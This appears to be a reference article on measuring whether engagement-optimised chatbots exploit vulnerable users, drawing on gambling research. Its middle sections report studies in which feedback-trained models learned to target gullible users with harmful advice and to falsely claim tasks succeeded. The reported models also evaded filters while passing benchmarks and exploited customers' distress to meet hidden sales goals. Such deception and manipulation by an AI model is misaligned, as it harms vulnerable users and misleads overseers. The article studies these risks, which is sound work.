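# Measuring when engagement-optimised AI exploits vulnerable users

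## What engagement optimisation is and why gambling research bears on it

Engagement optimisation means training, selecting or adjusting an online service so that people use it more or rate it more highly. Engagement is how much a person uses the service, which companies measure in time, messages, return visits or spending. Social media companies and game studios have optimised for engagement for years, and some chatbot companies now do too.

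A company usually earns more from a chatbot when people keep using it. Some people stay because it is useful or amusing, and some because they are lonely, very young or unwell. A lonely evening and an enjoyable one look much the same in the company's usage figures, so it is hard to tell whether the company profits from its users' vulnerability. Gambling researchers have worked on a version of this problem for decades, and video game researchers met it again when studios began to sell loot boxes, which are items with randomised contents. Their methods and mistakes are the obvious place to start.

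### How companies raise engagement

A chatbot is a program that answers in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, statistical systems that produce text by predicting likely next words. An adaptive conversational agent is a chatbot that adjusts its replies to information it has gathered about the user, such as their school year, a recent break-up or a taste for being teased. A companion chatbot is one that a company offers as a friend, partner or character, such as Replika or Character.AI. People also use general-purpose chatbots as companions. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, cites a survey in which British teenagers' preferred "companion" was ChatGPT.

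Companies optimise engagement mainly through live comparisons, which engineers call A/B tests. A company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the chatbot and keeps whichever version scores better. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, was unusually open about this. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a second model to score possible replies, using signals collected automatically from users' conversations. The chatbot then discarded low-scoring replies before the user saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations grew by up to 70%, and retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30%. The chatbot was tiny by today's standards, so those figures are dated, but the procedure would work the same way on a modern system.

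*Blending Is All You Need*, a later paper from Chai, shows what such a test counts. A user is "engaged" at a given moment if they interact with the chatbot within a short window around it. E is the share of a group who are engaged at that moment, and the score of a new version is a simple ratio:

r = E(new version) / E(existing version)

A ratio above 1 means that the new version retains people better. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) justifies the measure by arguing that good conversations keep people for longer. They often do, but the ratio would rise just as much if the new version were merely harder to leave.

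Companies can also train the model itself on users' ratings, as Meta did with the heart emojis that people attach to replies they like. But approval and time spent are different targets, and raising one may not raise the other. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version trained most strongly for hearts used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat.

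Other methods operate outside the model. Stored memories of past conversations make later ones more personal, and notifications bring people back. Some apps sell subscriptions or extras. JCOTS also lists login streaks, points, unlockable clothes for a character, teasing last lines, and replies that make a user feel guilty for leaving. Few of these methods are harmful in every setting. A follow-up question at the end of a reply may only prolong the conversation, or it may help a newcomer work out what to ask. The commission also notes that a feature can do harm even if no developer intended it to.

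### Who uses chatbots, and for what

About half of American adults use chatbots, about a quarter use them daily, and 4% use them "almost constantly", according to a February survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Most of this use is searching for information and doing office work. One adult in ten has turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4%, or roughly ten million people, have done so for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five gets emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

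Estimates of teenagers' chatbot use depend a good deal on who runs the survey and how the questions are worded. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots, about three in ten did so daily, and 12% had sought emotional support or advice from one. A year later the JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 90% had used a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds had used one for schoolwork and also either as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Use probably grew between the surveys, but they can't be read as a single trend because their wording differs. For example, asking ChatGPT whether one will pass chemistry counts under JED's broader wording but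 might not under the earlier survey's.

Use also starts below the official minimum age, which is 13 on the most popular chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 young people. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, and 47% of teenagers used AI in their free time at least weekly. Those who had used it the day before had spent about an hour on it. Yet only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey. The institute suggests that teenagers may see AI as a practical tool or, more worryingly, that they may be uneasy about their own use. Either way, time spent is a poor measure of how much good a product does.

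Dedicated companion apps are still a small business. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counted 337 that earned revenue, with combined mobile revenue of $82 million in the first half of 2025. Most people who confide in a chatbot probably do so with a general-purpose one.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

A loot box is a video game item with randomised contents, such as weapons or costumes, and is often bought with real money. The most desirable contents appear least often. *Loot box engagement* (Montiel, Basterra-González et al., 2022) cites research in which 56% of the mobile games containing loot boxes were rated suitable for seven-year-olds.

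Scholars disagree about whether loot boxes are gambling. Some say a loot box has the same parts as a slot machine: a condition for playing, a random draw and a reward. But they would call it gambling in structure only if players can both buy and sell the prizes. Others reply that the prizes have real value to players whether or not anyone can cash them in. Governments were similarly divided when Montiel and colleagues wrote. Belgium and the Netherlands treated loot boxes as illegal gambling, while Britain prohibited only those with contents that players could sell outside the game. All 16 studies in the review surveyed people at a single point in time, so they are weak evidence that loot boxes cause harm.

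Problem gambling is gambling that a person cannot control well and that damages their life. The usual survey measure is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which has nine questions about the past 12 months. Six cover whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose, needed larger sums for the same excitement, gone back another day to win back losses, borrowed money or sold things to gamble, felt that they might have a problem, or been told so by other people. The other three cover health problems, money problems in the household, and guilt. The Gambling Commission's *Problem gambling screens* prints the questions in full. Each answer scores 0 for "never", 1 for "sometimes", 2 for "most of the time" or 3 for "almost always", so totals range from 0 to 27. The 2025 results below come from the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, except the figures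 for a score of 0, which are the remainder after subtracting the other bands.

| PGSI score | Official band | All adults | Adults who gambled in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reported problems | 86.3% (includes non-gamblers) | 76.9% |
| 1–2 | Low risk | 7.8% | 13.2% |
| 3–7 | Moderate risk | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| 8 or more | Problem gambling | 2.4% | 4.0% |

People can reach a score of 8 in different ways. One person might answer "sometimes" to eight of the nine questions, while another answers "almost always" to two, "most of the time" to a third and "never" to the rest. The index puts both in the top band but leaves out someone who scores 7, though that person also has visible trouble. It also misses the effects on people who don't gamble but are close to someone who does, apart from one question that gamblers answer about money problems in their household.

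Even the headline rate of problem gambling depends on the survey method. SBC News (2026), a trade outlet, compared two British surveys for 2024 that used the same index. The rate was 1% of adults in the health service's survey and 2.7% in the Gambling Commission's. According to the Commission's research, a good part of the gap between online and in-person surveys arises because people report fewer problems when an interviewer is present. The index has been in use for 25 years, and chatbot researchers have no measure as well established.

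### How far the analogy goes

The most popular argument for comparing chatbots with gambling concerns unpredictable rewards. A slot machine pays out after a varying number of plays. Psychologists call this pattern variable-ratio reinforcement, and it is good at keeping people playing. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* argues that a chatbot's replies work in a similar way because they are personal, immediate and often surprising, so any message might bring comfort or a solved problem. *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy* recounts that critics of social media made the same argument earlier about notifications, calling it the "slot machine effect".

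The idea is plausible, but so far it rests mostly on resemblance. The theory has unresolved problems even when applied to gambling. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* cites evidence that habits form more readily when outcomes are predictable, which fits badly with the textbook account of gambling.

Gambling companies take a large share of their revenue from a small share of their customers, and a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that companion chatbots likewise depend on keeping people online for as long as possible. How far this is true depends on how the chatbot company makes its money. Under a flat monthly subscription, a user who chats for a hundred hours pays the same as one who chats for two and costs more to serve, so the company wants the customer to renew but has no direct reason to want the extra 98 hours. Advertising,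 paid extras and per-message charges bring the incentive closer to a casino's.

Gamblers and chatbot users are often young. According to the Gambling Commission, 10.4% of British gamblers aged 18 to 24 score 8 or more on the PGSI, compared with 0.8% of those aged 75 and over. It is unknown whether problematic chatbot use follows a similar pattern with age.

The differences matter more for anyone trying to measure harm. A chatbot involves no stake. It also has no fixed odds, so a regulator cannot require developers to publish them, as China and South Korea did for loot boxes in games. The main harm to the user is also usually not financial. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, users wrote of grief, anger and loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal but grants that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition.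 Gambling researchers can start with bank statements, but chatbot researchers have to start with hours of use, which may have been well spent.

Chatbots can do good, sometimes for the people most at risk. JCOTS cites studies in which users became less lonely, depressed or anxious. The studies were small and short, and in one the gains at two months had become negligible by three. Still, they are enough to rule out treating heavy use by a lonely person as harm in itself. Clinical terms are also unsettled. *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically* describes online gambling problems as well recognised and "AI addiction" as questionable, and recommends looking at whether a person's daily functioning suffers.

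Chatbots also vary more from user to user than gambling products do. Two players who buy the same loot box normally face the same odds, so a researcher can examine the box once and know what both were offered. Two users of one chatbot have different conversations, and the replies may change as the system gathers information about each user. The replies also read like a person's. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that knowing a chatbot is a program may not stop people from responding to it as if it had a mind. Slot machines have no comparable effect, so the gambling analogy may understate this risk.

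On balance, the comparison with gambling gives researchers good reason to study the heaviest and most vulnerable users separately, and to be careful about cause and effect. There is little reason to assume from it that chatbots addict people as slot machines do.

### Effect size, confounding and randomised comparison

All of this research uses three statistical ideas. The first, effect size, is how large a difference is, not how sure we can be that it isn't due to chance. In Meta's live test, Han and colleagues raised heart reactions by 28%, and with a million prompts in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. But the rise was from 0.1% of replies to 0.128%, or 28 extra hearts in every 100,000 replies. An average change that small could reflect a slight change in everyone or a large one in a few people, and the distinction is crucial for vulnerable users.

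Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both use and harm, creating a misleading association between them. In the JED survey, students who used AI while in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Bullying at school, for example, could cause both the chatbot use and the poor mental health. Distress may also lead students to use chatbots, rather than the reverse. JED's head of research told NPR that the data cannot show which explanation is correct. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist outside the project, said that preliminary data from other researchers suggest distress and chatbot use may each contribute to the other.

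A randomised comparison deals with both difficulties by assigning users to versions at random. Each group then has roughly equal numbers of bullied, lonely and sleepless students, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the version they used. Chatbot companies can already do this, since every A/B test is a randomised comparison. The tests at Chai and Meta measured minutes, return visits and hearts. A test for exploitation would also have to measure how the users were doing.

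## How training for engagement can single out vulnerable users

A chatbot can learn to exploit lonely or gullible people without anyone at the company intending it. If the company trains the chatbot on users' reactions, and some users react well to replies that are bad for them, the chatbot can end up giving those users harmful replies and everyone else ordinary ones. Researchers have produced this outcome with simulated users. It is unclear whether any commercial chatbot behaves this way, but several companies train or select their models in ways that could cause it.

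### From a thumbs-up to a targeted reply

A language model gives each possible reply to a message a probability, and the service draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose someone writes that they stopped drinking a month ago and badly want a beer tonight. Most of the model's possible replies would encourage them to hold out, but a few would tell them that one beer can't hurt. The company records the person's reaction to the reply, which might be a thumbs-up, a heart or another message. In the next round of training, engineers adjust the model so that well-received replies become more likely and badly received ones less likely.

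If people in this position like being told to have the beer, the model will drift towards telling them to. This is ordinary sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Targeting also requires that users differ and that the differences show in the model's input, which includes earlier messages and any stored notes about the user. If dependent people reward permissive replies and independent people penalise them, signs of dependence help to predict which reply will score well. Training then teaches the model to use those signs, without anyone having to label a user as vulnerable.

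A formula shows why it may not help that such users are rare. In an idealised version of this training, the probability of a reply y to an input x changes as follows:

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here r is the reply's expected rating, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. The input x includes the cues about the user, so the adjustment is separate for each kind of user. The formula doesn't include each group's share of users, so with unlimited data, a group that makes up 2% of users would get replies fitted to its reactions as closely as a group that makes up half. Real training has limited data and adjusts one set of parameters for everybody, which might protect small groups, but experiments are needed to show how much.

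### The experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on this question in four settings, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, it talked to a batch of users simulated by a second language model, which also rated the replies. The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and the worst-rated sixteenth, to stand in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They trained the model towards the good examples and away from the bad ones, then repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

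| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a temptation, such as drinking, theft or violence, and likes replies that support it | Encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
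| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rates the chatbot well after a pleasant first try | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | The wording of the question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the Llama model.

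These runs assumed that every user rewards harmful replies, which is implausible for people seeking help with an addiction. So the researchers divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. One group had background notes implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour. The other group had notes implying independence, and gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising the rest appropriately. When the researchers wrote two almost identical profiles that differed only in the person's character traits, the same model gave good advice to one and bad advice to the other. The model also learned to target gullible users when the notes did not state that they were gullible.

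The result is strong evidence that rarity alone doesn't protect vulnerable users, but much weaker evidence about how often targeting happens. The 2% finding comes from one of four settings, and each conversation in that setting consisted of a single reply. The two groups also came from different written instructions, so their profiles may have been easier to tell apart than real people are. Few users start a conversation with a summary of their character, though a chatbot that stores memories of past conversations may have something close to one.

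### Why tests and safeguards missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often barely moved, even for models trained on a population in which everyone rewarded harm. The model trained with 2% gullible users scored no differently from the original. One would expect this if the harmful behaviour depends on cues that the benchmark questions don't contain. Benchmarks can also miss other effects of user feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that ratings from a single user could change a model's answers for everyone while its general test scores held steady.

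One of the two remedies the team tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk, but they improved the benchmark scores. A developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The other remedy used a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that judged conversations against written principles and another that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was reliably the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to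 visit New York in such weather. In therapy conversations, the filter flagged most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

Theorists disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the idealised training described above and traces sycophancy to people's preferences, not to errors in modelling them. It proposes correcting the reward as the best solution. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can cure sycophancy, because a person's choice between two replies does not show whether the chosen reply was better or just more agreeable. The two positions are compatible if the correction uses something other than users' approval. Neither paper establishes what happens to a small group whose preferences differ from the majority's.

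### What later work adds

Nobody could ethically repeat the therapy experiment on real people, since it would mean training a chatbot to encourage relapses. The original team also tried longer conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had with one or two steps. Since then, other researchers have studied parts of the mechanism separately.

People seem to reward sycophancy and friend-like behaviour in AI models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people in 52 countries to talk to four versions of a small Llama model without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained two of the versions on preferences that these participants and others gave two years earlier. People preferred the trained versions, which were also more sycophantic (by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale) and more inclined to act like a friend (by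 0.6 points). Both traits were associated with higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for reply length. But specific, concrete answers were associated with even higher ratings, so people were rewarding useful qualities as well.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that targeting is easy. One trained version learned settings for each participant, while the other learned only from everyone's pooled preferences. The personal settings raised ratings by just 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers weren't looking for vulnerable people, though, so the effect on them may differ from this average.

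Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the four versions in the right order overall, but they picked the real person's favourite in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. This weakens the 2024 experiment somewhat, because simulated users may be good enough for learning what people like on average, but targeting depends on how an unusual minority reacts.

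In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers on 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. They also looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, these risky conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements, often with signs of regret. If users rate a conversation highly before they come to regret acting on it, training on that rating would reward the responses that led to the regret.

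Real users sometimes approve of replies that may harm them, but Anthropic's training did not simply reproduce this preference. The researchers tested a preference model, which stands in for human judges during training, on 360 prompts written to invite risky replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not make risky ones much more or less common. So the preference model was not driving the behaviour, at least on these artificial prompts, but it wasn't preventing it either.

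Finally, there is clear evidence that current models can act on a hint of vulnerability. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and compared their replies to customers who mentioned a difficulty with their replies to customers who didn't. Twelve of the models used the customer's distress or shortage of money to push the goal. In one case, a customer told an airline's assistant that money was extremely tight, and for that reason the assistant urged them to take a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. Without the hidden goal, the same model recommended the refund every time.

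The models differed widely. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pursued the sales goal, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to press customers who were short of money than those who weren't. The newest Gemini model in the test exploited distress and money worries more than most of the models did. Because the goal came from a written instruction, the study can't show that training on feedback causes models to target vulnerable users. It does show that many current models can already use a single sentence of disclosure to exploit the person who wrote it when given a reason to.

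### What companies have done

The best-documented case in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon found the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also reported that stored memories of users sometimes made the problem worse.

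OpenAI's checks failed much as the simulated experiment would suggest. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a release, and it went ahead because users had responded well. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, attributed the failure to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

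This account comes from OpenAI itself, and it supports the first half of the mechanism, that rewarding approval can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic. It contains no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users. The flattery was broad enough for ordinary users to notice within days. A change confined to a small group would probably have lasted longer, because most people, including the company's testers, would never have encountered it.

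Meta's experiment with heart reactions comes closer to training for retention. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users staying active. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of their first-day replies had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Hearts were rare, so the team raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to one in ten. They had noticed that hearts clustered in certain kinds of conversation, including ones in which people bonded with the chatbot. People who were attached to the chatbot probably had an influence on the training far out of proportion to their numbers, though the paper does not test this. In the live test, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which fits this reading.

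Meta's trained versions said "bye" more often than the original and asked about half as many follow-up questions, which does not fit a simple account of entrapment. The scoring model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, a more direct concern for people at risk, and the team relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

The companion app Chai openly used its reply-scoring model to get longer conversations and more return visits. Williams and colleagues cite this work, along with an interview with Replika's chief executive, as evidence that companies already improve chatbots in repeated rounds using live users' reactions. Judging from how such systems work, a scoring model that takes the conversation into account as well as the reply could learn to give higher scores to different replies for different people. Chai reported average gains across large groups, which cannot show whether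 lonely or unwell users were treated differently.

Unlike training, choosing between finished versions in an A/B test can't create targeting by itself. But if one version already treats a minority of users differently and this raises total engagement, the company will keep that version without knowing why it performed better.

### Why intentions and averages are poor guides

Knowing whether a company meant to exploit anyone reveals little about what its chatbot does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat intent as separate from incentives, secrecy and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way whenever doing so would raise its reward. In their example, a video service that maximises viewing time might steer people into a long series because, after several hours, they are reluctant to stop and waste the time already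 spent. Its engineers could honestly deny having planned this. Carroll and colleagues insist that the designers are still responsible for the result, and European law likewise covers harmful effects that nobody intended.

Looking for intent inside the model is no easier. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is poor evidence of either good or bad intentions. It is easier to establish how the chatbot treats different users, which audits with simulated vulnerable users can examine directly.

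The average user's experience is also a poor guide to how vulnerable users fare. An update could make 98% of users better off by one point on a 100-point wellbeing scale and the other 2% worse off by 30 points. The average would still rise by about 0.4 points, so the update would pass a test of average wellbeing. Testing more users would only make the company more confident in that result. Reading a random sample of conversations would not help much either. At the rate found for Claude, 1,000 conversations would contain about three with signs of severe vulnerability, too few to show whether the chatbot treats such people differently.

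## Deciding what counts as exploitation and who counts as vulnerable

To look beyond its averages, a company has to compare groups of users. Someone must first decide which users count as vulnerable and what counts as exploiting them. Neither question has a settled answer, and the answer chosen for each can change the result.

### A working definition

Most philosophers agree that exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, and that the exploiter has to gain something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) uses the treatment of trainee doctors as an example. Making interns work long hours for low pay may be exploitation, because hospitals or patients benefit, while insulting medical students is abuse, because nobody gains from it.

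Philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair, so a definition based on harm is easier to test. On this definition, a provider exploits users when it gains engagement or money from their vulnerability in a way that leaves them worse off. This is a working definition made for this reference, not a legal or standard academic one. To apply it, an investigator has to show four things:

1. The user is vulnerable, in a way that the investigator could have identified before any harm occurred.
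2. The system's conduct bears on that vulnerability. The system may respond to signs of it, or it may do the same thing to everyone and affect vulnerable people more.
3. The provider gains engagement or money from that conduct.
4. The user ends up worse off than with a comparison system, which is another version of the service or no service at all.

The investigator doesn't have to show intent, because training can produce exploitative replies that nobody planned. Researchers who study "dark patterns", or manipulative designs, often take the same view. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites an established definition that covers designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended.

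A provider doesn't have to make a profit to exploit a user. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who takes unfair advantage and then loses money through unforeseen costs is still an exploiter. A company can therefore exploit a subscriber whose long conversations cost more to run than the subscription brings in.

### Hard cases

Suppose a widower talks to a companion chatbot for four hours every evening. Since he started, he has slept better and begun phoning his daughter again. He is vulnerable and the company gains from his use, but he is better off, so this is heavy use and not exploitation. Hours of use alone can't show whether someone is being exploited. Some lonely users benefit from chatbots, but *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) cites research in which extensive use increased loneliness. The widower's case is harder if another version of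 the chatbot would have done him as much good in one hour. Whether he is worse off then depends on what he would have done with the other three hours.

Persuasion can also draw on a person's troubles without exploiting the person. A customer might tell a budgeting assistant that they are behind on the rent, and the assistant might cite this as a reason to buy a £5 debt planner. Jiang and colleagues would label the reply exploitative because it uses the customer's disclosure to sell. The label makes sense in their experiment, where the option being sold was never the one the model recommended on its own. But if the planner saves the customer £200 in late fees, the customer has gained from the advice.

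Carroll and colleagues discuss secrecy as another way to tell manipulation from persuasion, since people usually know when someone is trying to persuade them. But secrecy would be a poor requirement here because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, manipulative design can work even on people who are aware of it.

Most bad products lose customers, so their makers don't gain from the harm. But a chatbot might have such a poor memory that anxious users have to explain their troubles again every night, which would upset them and make their conversations longer. This case meets all four conditions, though it seems odd to call a memory fault exploitation. A company that notices the longer conversations and leaves the fault alone is profiting from its users' anxiety.

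A company can harm a user without exploiting them if it gains nothing from the harm. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes an isolated person who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion chatbot over more than a year. An update then made the chatbot colder, and the user felt rejected, grieved and stopped using it. The update did harm, but it wasn't exploitation, because the company lost a devoted user. The preceding year may have been exploitation, depending on how the person would have fared without the chatbot.

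### The differential effect

The main quantity for comparing groups is the differential effect:

differential effect = (effect on vulnerable users) − (effect on others)

Each effect is the average harm score of people who use the tested system, minus the average score of similar people who use the comparison system. Higher scores mean more harm. "Vulnerable users" are the people investigators classified as vulnerable before the test began, and "others" are everyone else. Both groups need the same harm scale and the same comparison system.

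Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's scores vary. A rise of 0.30 SD would move someone with an average score above about 62% of people.

Jiang and colleagues made the same kind of subtraction with exploitative replies instead of harm. They measured how much the hidden sales goal increased such replies to customers with a difficulty, then subtracted the increase for customers who had said the opposite, such as that money was no issue. Across nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money, 6.7 points for distressed customers and −3.4 points for customers who said they didn't understand the subject. The negative figure means that the goal increased exploitative replies less for customers who said they didn't understand the subject than for those who said they did. These figures only describe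 what the models wrote, as nobody measured whether customers followed the advice.

A differential effect can mislead when reported alone. If a chatbot reduces harm by 0.40 SD in most users and by 0.10 SD in vulnerable ones, the differential effect is +0.30 SD even though both groups are better off on average. If it increases harm by 0.30 SD in both groups, the differential effect is zero. Investigators should report the effect in each group as well as the difference, and should suspect exploitation only if the chatbot increases harm in vulnerable users.

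### Different replies or different reactions

Vulnerable users can fare worse either because a system gives them different replies (unequal treatment) or because the same replies harm them more (unequal susceptibility). Three hypothetical products show the difference.

| Product | Replies to vulnerable users | Effect on others | Effect on vulnerable users | Differential effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
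| Study helper | Same as for others | 0 SD | 0 SD | 0 SD |
| Companion app | Same as for others | 0.05 SD | 0.30 SD | 0.25 SD |
| Coaching app | Different | 0 SD | 0.30 SD | 0.30 SD |

The companion app might plead with every user not to leave. Most would close it anyway, but lonely users would stay up late. Joshi and colleagues cite a study of real companion apps in which chatbots used guilt or the fear of missing out in 37% of the conversations that users tried to end. These tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The coaching app might instead vary its message, telling confident users that they can manage alone and insecure ones that they can't cope without it.

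An auditor who compares replies would catch the coaching app and miss the companion app. A trial that measures harm could catch both, but it might not show which replies caused it. The coaching app's developer could stop it from undermining users who seem insecure, but the companion app's developer would have to remove the pleading, probably for everyone.

A good chatbot should respond differently to someone in crisis, so the goal is not to give every user identical replies. Identical replies don't rule out exploitation either. If most of the extra hours people spend on a companion app come from lonely users, the company is profiting from their loneliness, even if the app hasn't singled them out.

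### Catalogues of manipulative design

Several research groups have catalogued manipulative chatbot designs, which helps investigators to decide what conduct to look for. Joshi and colleagues, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, list 37 dark patterns in five groups:

- collecting and keeping more personal data than users expect
- misleading users about facts or about the chatbot itself
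- prolonging use
- simulating a social or emotional bond
- pressing users to spend money

One of the 37 is "Targeting Users when Vulnerable", for example by showing an advertisement at a weak moment. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies were doing this.

Finding a listed dark pattern is often weak evidence of exploitation. When the team asked about furniture for a certain style of room, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions. The report classes this as prompting people to overshare, though a human decorator would ask the same question. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a benchmark that found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. Because the benchmark flags so many conversations, it can't identify the ones in which a company exploited somebody.

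Classifications are more useful when they connect the reply to the user's situation. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) codes what a vulnerable person discloses together with the companion's response, so researchers can see whether a chatbot calms despair or echoes it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) separates designs that distort people's sense of time from those that make a program seem to have feelings, such as a chatbot that appealed to "the love that we shared".

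Manipulative tactics also vary with the vulnerability. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the models mostly offered distressed customers relief and told those short of money that the cost was a saving or an investment. When customers had nobody to talk to, the models most often presented themselves as someone to rely on. A test that covers only one kind of vulnerability could therefore miss most of the problem.

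### Fixed groups and passing circumstances

The traditional way to identify vulnerable people is to list groups. The Belmont Report, an influential 1979 American document on research ethics, named racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, recount the criticism that such lists can overlook some sources of harm, yet grow until they include nearly everyone. A list that names teenagers, for example, would include millions who come to no harm from chatbots and leave out a 45-year-old whose marriage has just ended. In a report on companion apps, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, add that a companion chatbot can harm people who were not previously vulnerable.

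Rogers and colleagues sort vulnerability by its source instead. Inherent vulnerability comes from being human and varies with factors such as age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as losing one's home in a flood. Pathogenic vulnerability arises when an abusive relationship, an unjust society or a misguided attempt to help makes a person's vulnerability worse. According to *Enriching the concept of vulnerability in research ethics*, scholars now agree on analysing the sources of vulnerability but not on how to do so in practice. The EU AI Act combines the two approaches by listing age, disability and social or economic situation.

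Fixed groups are easier to study because a person's age band, for example, rarely changes during a three-month trial. Circumstances are often more relevant, but they can change quickly, and someone in crisis on Monday may be fine by Friday. A careful study would record both and specify what each person is vulnerable to, since someone short of money may be susceptible to a sales pitch but not to flattery.

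A chatbot may cause pathogenic vulnerability by creating the dependence that its operator later profits from. If researchers classify users after six months of use, people the chatbot has made dependent will seem to have been vulnerable from the start. Researchers should therefore classify people before they use the system, and count any new dependence as a possible harm.

### Identifying vulnerable users, and the cost of mistakes

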